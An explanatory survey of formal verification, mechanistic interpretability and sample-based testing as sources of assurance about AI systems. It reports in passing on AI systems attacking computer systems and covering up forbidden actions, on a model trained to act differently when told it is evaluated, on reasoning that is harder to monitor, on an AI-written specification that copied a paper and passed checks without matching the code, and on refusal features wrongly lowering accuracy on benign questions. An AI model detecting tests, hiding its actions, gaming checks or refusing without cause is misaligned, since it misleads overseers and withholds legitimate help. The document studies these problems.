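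These proofs establish much less about each library than the seL4 proof does about the kernel. A library that got every answer wrong without crashing would satisfy the property unless a test checked its answers. The proofs also cover only the parts of a library that the tests run. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed memory budget and a model of how Linux behaves. As OpenNET notes, they don't rule out problems caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware.

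Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering an x86 Linux program of a common type from start to finish.

Other projects have proved properties that matter more directly to users. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified libsignal, the standard implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions. A reviewer can leave the proof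 to the checker and concentrate on those 26,000 lines, which must be right for the guarantee to hold.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model makes things up. The checker checks only the proof, so someone still has to make sure that it proves the right statement.

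Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who asked an AI tool to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool's translation defined x as a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic an if-then claim is true whenever its condition can't be met. The false claim therefore became provable, and any proof checker would have accepted the proof.

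Software specifications can go wrong in similar ways. Tolmach and Klaus also describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially copied a model from the original paper on the algorithm Etcd uses. The copy passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal specifications written by leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

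Ordinary testing can help catch these errors. In the same project as the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. A proof can't show that this description matches CPython, the standard version of Python, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences involved known edge cases.

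A proof can also depend on software outside its scope. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, proofs provide assurance that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

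### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Two of the paper's contributors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had argued for a similar programme in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023).

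ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work in this area. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the work into long-term research on the underlying theory and tools, and projects that apply current methods to real problems. The goal is AI that people can trust where they now have to supervise every step.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to such proposals partly because of size. He develops a widely used software-testing tool and supports formal verification as one method among several, but he says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle. The largest network in the yearly verification competition is much smaller than that, so his objection is still reasonable for direct proofs about large models.

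Some researchers are more optimistic. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote abstract from the programming-languages conference PLDI, describes methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and offer stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red-teaming.

Omohundro agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that verifying a large transformer directly is unlikely to be practical. He proposes putting a much simpler program, a gatekeeper, between the AI and the equipment it controls. The AI can use any computation to produce a plan, but it must also supply a proof that the plan meets a formal specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the plan if the check fails. Engineers then need to verify only the gatekeeper and the surrounding software and hardware, which they can design with verification in mind.

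This arrangement avoids the problem of the network's size but still requires a specification. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof based on a world model doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the world model is accurate enough, and he would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dickson (2024) develops this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone, a verifier would need an accurate model of what the sequence does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof that a chatbot never spreads misinformation would require a model of the people who read its answers and pass them on. It would also require a definition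 of misinformation, which is hard to write because even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

These difficulties have little to do with the number of states the AI system has. An electronic sign beside a bridge might have only two states, "bridge safe" and "bridge closed", but proving that it never misleads drivers would require a model of the bridge, including its corrosion and traffic.

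Conversely, a system with an enormous number of possible inputs can have a simple specification. There are 4^1000, or about 10^602, DNA sequences of 1,000 letters, but a gatekeeper program could restrict a synthesis machine to those on an approved list. The property "never make a sequence that isn't on the list" is precise, and the program could be short enough to verify. Omohundro says he and Tegmark had this kind of check in mind, with a biosafety board choosing the sequences, and that they never proposed having a machine work out which sequences are safe.

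Dickson's example of simulating a human body is therefore much harder than the task Omohundro describes. But even with the list, the board has to judge whether each sequence is safe, using the usual scientific methods, and it may make mistakes. It would also have to decide whether to approve short fragments that a customer could later join into something dangerous. The proof would guarantee that the machine follows the board's decisions, which is useful if the main threat is an AI system or an intruder trying to get round them.

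Such a rule is much harder to write for a chatbot that gives medical or political advice, because almost any sentence can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. Gatekeepers suit actions that pass through a narrow channel and have clear rules, such as logging in, moving money or reading a file. An AI system for open-ended conversation would need other safeguards for most of what it does.

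Dickson also argues that verifying software removes only part of the risk in a physical system. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof didn't cover the landing or a possible short circuit in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

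This comparison understates the value of a proof when an attacker can reach a system only through its software, because proving that the software has no exploitable flaw could then remove most of the risk. It overstates the value when an attacker has several ways in, because the attacker can switch to another, whereas a short circuit doesn't become more likely just because the software has improved.

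Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with world models and specifications. Results from 2026 fit this so far. AI systems have written millions of lines of valid proof about software, while Tolmach and Klaus report that specification has become the bottleneck. Dickson also doubted that even AI as capable as human experts would greatly speed up the modelling of physics and biology. The software proofs don't test that prediction, because people had already written precise descriptions of processors and of protocols such as Signal's.

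Another proposal is to use AI mainly to produce verified software, instead of deploying general AI systems that act on their own. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified software but doubts it can replace such systems. Machine learning does some tasks better than any explicit program, so companies that avoided it would be at a disadvantage. He also points out that a user can turn a question-answering tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying out the answer automatically.

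Even with a good specification, people have to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. Dickson notes that a buyer can't easily confirm that a DNA synthesis machine exactly matches the verified design, and that someone talking to a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is answering. A person who has a copy of the software can compare it with the verified version bit by bit. Dickson concludes that proofs about hardware and remote services would have to be combined with continuous physical inspections, and doubts that leading AI companies would agree to such inspections.

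## Whether a network can be explained in less space than it occupies

Engineers can't write contracts for the parts of a trained network until they know what the parts do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by working backwards from a network's weights to an algorithm that a person can follow. Critics say this is hopeless for large models because any explanation short enough to read would leave out nearly everything. This is another form of the argument from size, but it concerns the length of a description rather than the number of inputs or functions.

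Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. They think it unlikely that anyone could distil its behaviour into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that a short description can capture a model's main features, but they expect many of the risks to lie in the unusual cases it leaves out.

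### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a stronger conclusion from the history of expert systems. These programs, popular in the 1980s, ran on IF-THEN rules that their makers wrote after interviewing specialists. Cheng argues that a full explanation of a language model, meaning a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input, would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have proved strictly weaker than language models, so the rules can't cover everything the model does. Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones no set of rules captures.

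The history shows only that the rules people wrote were too weak. Those rules were limited to what specialists could put into words, and specialists often can't say how they reach a judgement. Rules extracted from a trained network wouldn't have that limitation.

Someone could write out gpt-oss-120b as a list of rules such as "multiply this number by 0.25 and add the result to that one". Every rule would be readable, and the list would give the same outputs as the model. If any list of readable rules counts as an expert system, then this one is an expert system as capable as the model, and Cheng's premise is false. If a list counts only when it is short enough for a person to read in full, the failures of the 1980s don't prove that all such lists must fail, because that proof would need an argument about length.

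The part the rules leave out may also be less valuable than the part they cover. A model might add any two numbers correctly and also recite a thousand random telephone numbers. One short rule covers all the additions. No rule can shorten the list of telephone numbers, but for most purposes that list is worth less than the ability to add.

Cheng also considers having a larger AI system explain a smaller one, and objects that someone would then have to explain the larger system. That is a problem if people have to take the larger system's explanation on trust. But if the larger system supplies a proof, a small program can check it, as Rocq's core program did with Claude's proofs about software libraries, without anyone having to explain Claude.

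### The shortest exact description

The argument about length can be made precise. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes the same function as the model. Suppose a reader can work out the model's output for every input from an explanation of E bits, and a program of R bits can do the reader's part. Together, the explanation and this program compute the function, so E + R ≥ K. The explanation therefore needs at least K − R bits. Cheng cites a result of this kind, the "Complexity Gap Theorem", by which any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs.

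R includes whatever the reader already knows. "Sort these numbers" is a complete explanation for someone who knows how to sort, but anyone else needs a longer one.

K can also be much smaller than the file that stores the model. Adding a billion zero weights makes the file larger but can leave the function, and therefore K, unchanged. So the terabytes that Hendrycks and Hiscott mention don't set a minimum length for an explanation.

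Nobody knows K for a large language model, but a kilobyte is certainly too little. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits to store, so a thousand of them take about 4 kilobytes and can almost never be encoded in less. If a model has memorised a thousand such arbitrary facts, no complete explanation of it fits in a paragraph, at least for a reader who doesn't already know them. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right about exact explanations of whole models.

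Even a short description of a network may not help people understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanation as a kind of compression, but note that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents. They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise beyond their training data, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

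The bound applies only to explanations that reproduce a function exactly. An explanation can be much shorter if it is approximate or supports only a single property. Suppose a program of a million lines divides only by a variable n, which starts at 1, and every line that changes n sets it to the larger of 1 and some other number. The statement "n is always at least 1" is then enough to show that the program never divides by zero. A person has to read only that statement, although a computer still has to check every line to confirm that none changes n in any other way.

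The proof covers every unusual case without describing any of them. An explanation can therefore omit the details of rare cases and still rule out a particular danger in all of them, a possibility Hendrycks and Hiscott don't account for in their objection. However, a programmer would have put the proven property into the program on purpose. Training doesn't ensure that a network has such a property, so only experiments can show whether trained networks have useful properties with short proofs.

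### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran such an experiment on very small transformers. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all and measure each network's accuracy exactly. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

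Even here, an exact description would be long. Each network has 8,320 weights, which take up about 33 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The description "output the largest number" is far shorter, but it is wrong for the about 13,000 inputs on which an average network makes a mistake. A plain list of those mistakes, with 24 bits for each input and 6 for each wrong answer, would take about 50 kilobytes, more than the weights.

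Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer gives each item in its input a share of its "attention", which determines how strongly that item affects the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and its position in the sequence hardly matters. The network then copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 38, 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38, so the network outputs 40.

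Gross and colleagues then devised 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy, which rely on this account to different degrees. The simplest doesn't use the account at all and runs the network on every input. Another runs it only on sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They prove that if a network of this design is right on all the simpler sequences related to an input, it is also right on that input. For the input (12, 50, 31, 7), the simpler sequences include (12, 50, 12, 7) and (31, 50, 31, 7).

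The proofs that take the least computation also rely on small numbers getting little attention. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about their combined effect. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof by Gross and colleagues | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (about 1.4 × 10^14) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
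| Try sequences of at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up effects | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its result is less than five percentage points weaker. Its computational advantage grows quickly with longer inputs. Ten numbers allow 2^60, or about 10^18, sequences, which is 69 billion times as many as four numbers allow, but by the paper's formula the second proof would need only about six times as much work.

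Proofs that take less computation give weaker guarantees because they must allow for the worst possible behavior in any part of the network they leave unexplained. Part of the loss comes from bounding related effects separately, which is also a weakness of interval arithmetic. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average part of one effect into the other before bounding them, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

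They found no such remedy for small irregular errors. The rule that larger numbers get more attention comes from one dominant pattern in the network's attention scores, about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only this pattern barely changes the scores. But the scores are a product of several matrices, and when the team simplified each matrix separately, they had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that ignores the signs has to allow for 100.

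This problem probably gets worse with size, because errors in a language model pass through dozens of layers, and these transformers had only one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behavior instead of worst-case proofs.

The experiment also bears on whether an explanation can be shorter than the network. The "unexplained dimensions" in the table are the free numbers needed to describe a network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Even the proofs that need the least computation leave roughly 4,000 to 8,000 of them, and the network has only 8,320 weights. So understanding the algorithm reduced the computation a proof needs by a factor of tens of millions but shortened the description by at most half.

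At a fixed proof length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks in which the main attention pattern was more dominant. A proof's guarantee can therefore measure how well an explanation fits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test explanations obtained by any other method. It credits the original paper and later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

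### Finding the part responsible for a behaviour

A larger network does many things, so researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. They look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself. A network with N neurons has 2^N subsets of neurons, so listing them all is infeasible.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines which questions about circuits can be answered quickly for every multilayer perceptron, a layered network that also forms part of every transformer layer. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some circuit of at most a given size matches the network's output on one particular input, so no known method does this quickly for every network. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty. For many of the hard questions, there is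 also no fast method guaranteed to come close to the best answer. Some other questions belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

An easier task is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works and contains at least one known neuron that it can't do without. A program can find one by listing the neurons in any order and searching for the point where switching them off, from the start of the list, breaks the behaviour. Such a point must exist, because the behaviour is intact with no neurons off and gone with all of them off. The program first tests the network with the first half of the list off. If the behaviour survives, the breaking point is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Each test halves the remaining stretch, so a million neurons take about 20 tests.

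The resulting circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, but researchers know one neuron whose removal is certain to break it. Each test takes one run of the network if the behaviour concerns a single input, but requires solving a separate verification problem if it concerns every input in a region.

A circuit can be larger than necessary even if removing any one of its components breaks it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two input bits, x1 and x2, and six components whose outputs the network combines with XOR. The network's output always equals x2. One component outputs x2 and two others output x1. These three form a working circuit because the two copies of x1 cancel out, and removing any one of the three breaks it. But removing both components that output x1 leaves only the one that outputs x2, which works on its own.

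Another working circuit combines x1 with a component that outputs 1 when x1 and x2 differ. It shares no components with the circuit made of x2 alone. So a circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only part of the network that can.

Researchers usually check a circuit by comparing it with the full network on sample inputs, so they face Arvan's objection that they have seen only a tiny subset of cases. Hadad and colleagues instead placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, with the same input to both, and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove a limit on how much their outputs could differ for every small change to a set of images.

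On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the allowed difference for all of these changes. All the certified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. For TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position as it taxies, the average circuit grew from 5.8 to 6.8 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. But the certified search took much longer than sampling. It took three minutes instead of a hundredth of a second for TaxiNet, and about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

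To test a circuit alone, researchers also have to choose values for the neurons outside it, often zero or each neuron's average. Hadad and colleagues found that between a third and two-thirds of the circuits chosen this way stayed faithful when the outside neurons could take any value they reach on slightly altered images. Their certified search again found circuits of similar size that all passed. The method has the same limits as the verifier it uses, so it can't yet certify circuits in large language models.

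The circuit a method finds may also depend on the choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common method finds markedly different circuits in a language model when researchers paraphrase the prompts. A circuit may therefore reflect quirks of the examples as well as the behaviour researchers want to explain. The paper's own method certifies that the circuit it finds would stay the same if the set of examples changed by up to a stated amount.

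### What partial explanations are used for

Hendrycks and Hiscott also based their case on the field's record up to May 2025. Researchers at DeepMind had spent months identifying some of the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a few active "features", had detected harmful intent in users' messages less reliably than a simpler method. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing individual mechanisms.

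Two leading industrial teams have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

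Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but bases much of the argument on urgency. AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude models, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

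The Jacobian lens, one of the newer tools, translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. It uses a single linear map for each layer, based on how small changes at that layer would affect what the model writes. If someone asks for the capital of the country Kyoto is in, for example, such a tool might show "Japan" before the model answers "Tokyo". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards unreliable measurements and more often reveals the intermediate ideas a model uses. The linear map leaves out most of the computation, but someone who wants to know whether a model is using a particular idea may not need the rest.

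Researchers can test a partial explanation by changing the mechanism it identifies. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to features that detect harm and a feature linked to refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature causes most of the drop on these questions, though it may play a smaller part in other kinds of refusal.

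Some researchers still hope to explain models neuron by neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that individual neurons in language models are sparsely active, have concise descriptions and behave predictably. They work for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Even if they are right, describing a model with ten million neurons at 20 words per neuron would take 200 million words, or about 2,000 long books. Nobody would read all of it, but a program could search it for the neurons involved in a particular decision.

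Anthropic already watches its models in production with monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

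## What testing on samples can and cannot establish

Most of what developers know about the safety of a large language model comes from running it on samples of inputs. Arvan is right that these tests cover only a tiny share of possible situations, but if the sample is random, that share doesn't affect how much developers can learn about the failure rate.

### The 3/n bound

A given number of random tests is equally good evidence about a model's failure rate whether there are 10^6 possible prompts or 10^4699. Suppose the model fails on one prompt in a thousand. Then 1,000 prompts in the smaller set and 10^4696 in the larger one cause failures. In both sets, a random prompt has a one in a thousand chance of causing a failure, so 3,000 random prompts would all pass less than 5% of the time. This is true even though 3,000 tests cover 0.3% of the smaller set and practically none of the larger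 one.

A system that fails with probability p on each test passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For small p this is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the failure rate were 3/n or more, the system would pass all n tests at most about one time in twenty. Passing all n tests therefore supports a failure rate below 3/n at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of possible inputs.

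| Clean tests | Failure rate they support | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | below 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | below 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | below 1 in a billion | 1 |

A system with a true failure rate of one in a million has a 37% chance of passing a million tests without a failure. If people then use it a billion times a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day.

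A company that answers a billion requests a day could run three billion tests with about three days of the same computing capacity. Judging the answers is harder, because a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 4,000 working years, so most of the judging has to be automatic. If the automatic judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, clean results are no evidence about that kind.

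### Life-critical software

Engineers ran into this limit decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. If the system reads ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 per mission, so it can fail on at most about 3 in 10^15 inputs. At that rate, running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would still take 114 years on average.

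The difficulty comes from the number of decisions per mission. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that reads only one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight controller must read its inputs many times a second, and engineers can't reduce that rate to make testing easier.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 fixes. However, the last of those bugs would cause a failure so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

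Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t0 hours without failure should assign a probability of t0/(t0 + t) to it surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a one in ten chance of surviving the next 9,000. An even chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure.

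Civil aviation sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has several critical systems.

Other evidence can justify more confidence before testing, but that evidence has to be strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to the first failure is a million hours must more or less believe that before testing. A good record with similar products helps little, because engineers rarely have enough such products and can't measure how similar they are.

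Proof is another possible source of confidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that it might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it had not yet done so for any. The seL4 kernel is arguably an example now.

### When use differs from testing

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a model fails on every request that contains a certain file format, and the format appears in only one in ten million prompts from the test distribution. A million tests will probably all pass, which gives a bound of three failures per million requests. If the model is later connected to a program that uses this format in one request in a thousand, the failure rate rises to one in a thousand, more than 300 times the bound.

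Testing can still bound the failure rate if the inputs in use differ from those in testing by a known, limited amount. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing, so n tests without a failure support a rate in use below 3c/n. With c = 10, a million such tests support a rate below 3 in 100,000. But if some inputs occur in use and never in testing, c is infinite and the tests give no bound.

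Forecasting methods for language models depend on the same assumption. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query in a small test set is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to billions of queries. This requires far fewer tests than the 3/n bound, but it assumes that the trend continues and that future queries resemble past ones. The paper suggests checking the second assumption as new data come in.

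An attacker deliberately violates the assumption that prompts in use are drawn the same way as the test prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in 10^12. A billion random prompts a day would produce about one failure every three years, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it every day and publish it for others. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that developers usually respond by searching for such prompts and training the model on them. They add that training against prompts found by one search method generally gives poor protection against those found by others.

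The bound also fails if the system can detect a test and behave differently in real use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Repeating the test more times would not have shown how much the cars polluted on the road.

### Systems that no behavioural test separates

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems. Like Arvan's argument from two functions, its central theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. If two systems differ only in interactions that a test can't include, an examiner can't use that test to tell them apart, however many times the examiner repeats it. Santos-Grueiro presents this as a conditional limit and accepts that tests can find failures and measure behaviour under the conditions they cover.

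A simulation shows how much failure rates can differ between testing and use. A program crosses a 10-by-10 grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests but only half the time in use. One version of the program always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees too few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs of each, the safe version failed 0.009% of the time and the risky version 0.008%. In use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Based on the tests, the usual statistics would have put the risky version's failure rate below about 0.015%, but its rate in use was more than 3,000 times that.

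Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with a "refuse" label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and a "comply" label when they said it was deployed. On new prompts, it did so every time if the announcement was worded as in training. When the announcement was reworded, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and usually gave no valid label. It chose "comply" in one of the 1,440 reworded cases that announced deployment. The switch between labels therefore depended on exact phrases, and testers who varied the wording would have noticed a problem. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a switch, but not that models often acquire one when nobody trains them to.

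The less a model's input reveals about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and use. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information, in nats, that the input gives about whether the model is being tested. If the input reveals nothing, I is zero and the model must behave the same way on average in both.

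Even very little information can matter, though. Suppose one real conversation in 10,000 contains a cue that never appears in tests. Averaged over equal numbers of tests and real conversations, the information I is only about 0.000035. A model that misbehaves exactly when the cue appears would pass every test and still misbehave in 100,000 of a billion daily conversations. That is a difference of 0.01 percentage points, and the formula allows a difference of up to 0.8.

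Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by replaying real conversations. They can also avoid the problem by checking a random sample of answers the model gave in real use. The 3/n bound then applies to the period the sample comes from, but any failure they find has already happened.

### One bad input among M

A sample with no failures can support the claim that the failure rate is very low, but it can't show that no failure exists. Suppose exactly one of M possible inputs causes a failure, each is equally likely to be that one, and a test reveals only whether the input it tries fails. A tester who never repeats an input is equally likely to find the failure on any try from the first to the Mth, so finding it takes (M + 1)/2 tries on average, or about M/2 when M is large.

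Changing the order of the tests does not improve on this. Until the bad input turns up, every test has the same result and rules out only the input just tried, so the chance of having found it after n tests is n/M. If the bad input is one particular string of 64 bits, the search takes about 9 × 10^18 tries on average, or almost 300 years at a billion per second. Each additional bit doubles that time. The argument from size is correct for this task and for the black-box version of Agarwal's statistical barrier.

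The calculation assumes that near misses give no hint. A six-digit lock that either opens or stays shut takes about 500,000 tries on average. If it clicks whenever a digit is right, 60 tries are always enough. Near misses on a network often give similar hints, because the probability of a bad answer may rise gradually as a prompt gets closer to one that produces it. An attacker who sees these probabilities can keep the changes to the prompt that raise them.

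The limit also disappears for someone who can read the weights, at least in simple cases. Suppose a network has four input bits and a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 + x4 − 2), and it fails exactly when this neuron is active. The neuron outputs 1 for the input 1011 and 0 for the other 15. A black-box tester needs about eight tries on average to find the failure. Someone reading the weights can find it immediately, because bits with positive weights must be 1 and the bit with a negative weight must be 0. With the same design on 64 bits, the black-box search takes centuries, while the reader only has to check the signs of 64 weights.

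A large trained network rarely has a single neuron that reveals a failure so plainly. The computation that causes the failure may be spread over many layers, and a designer may be able to hide a trigger so well that no feasible inspection finds it. So white-box access removes the M/2 limit but doesn't guarantee an easy search.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

White-box access may also help with failure rates that are too low to measure by ordinary sampling. One method, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Six fair dice all show a six once in 46,656 throws on average. If the dice are loaded to show a six half the time, this happens once in 64 throws. Loading the dice made the result 729 times as likely, so the tester divides its measured frequency by 729 and can estimate the true probability with far fewer throws.

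Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose words and symbols that each model produced on between one in 10^5 and one in 10^9 random inputs, and established the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of input. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once. Importance sampling, which used the model's internal gradients to favor inputs likely to produce the rare output, gave the best estimates overall. However, it has to find examples of that output, so it tends to fail when the input that triggers it is as hard to find as one particular 64-bit string.

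The other main method works without such an example. It splits the model's final internal activity in each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The resulting estimates also beat ordinary sampling, but their accuracy depends on how close to independent the two parts are.

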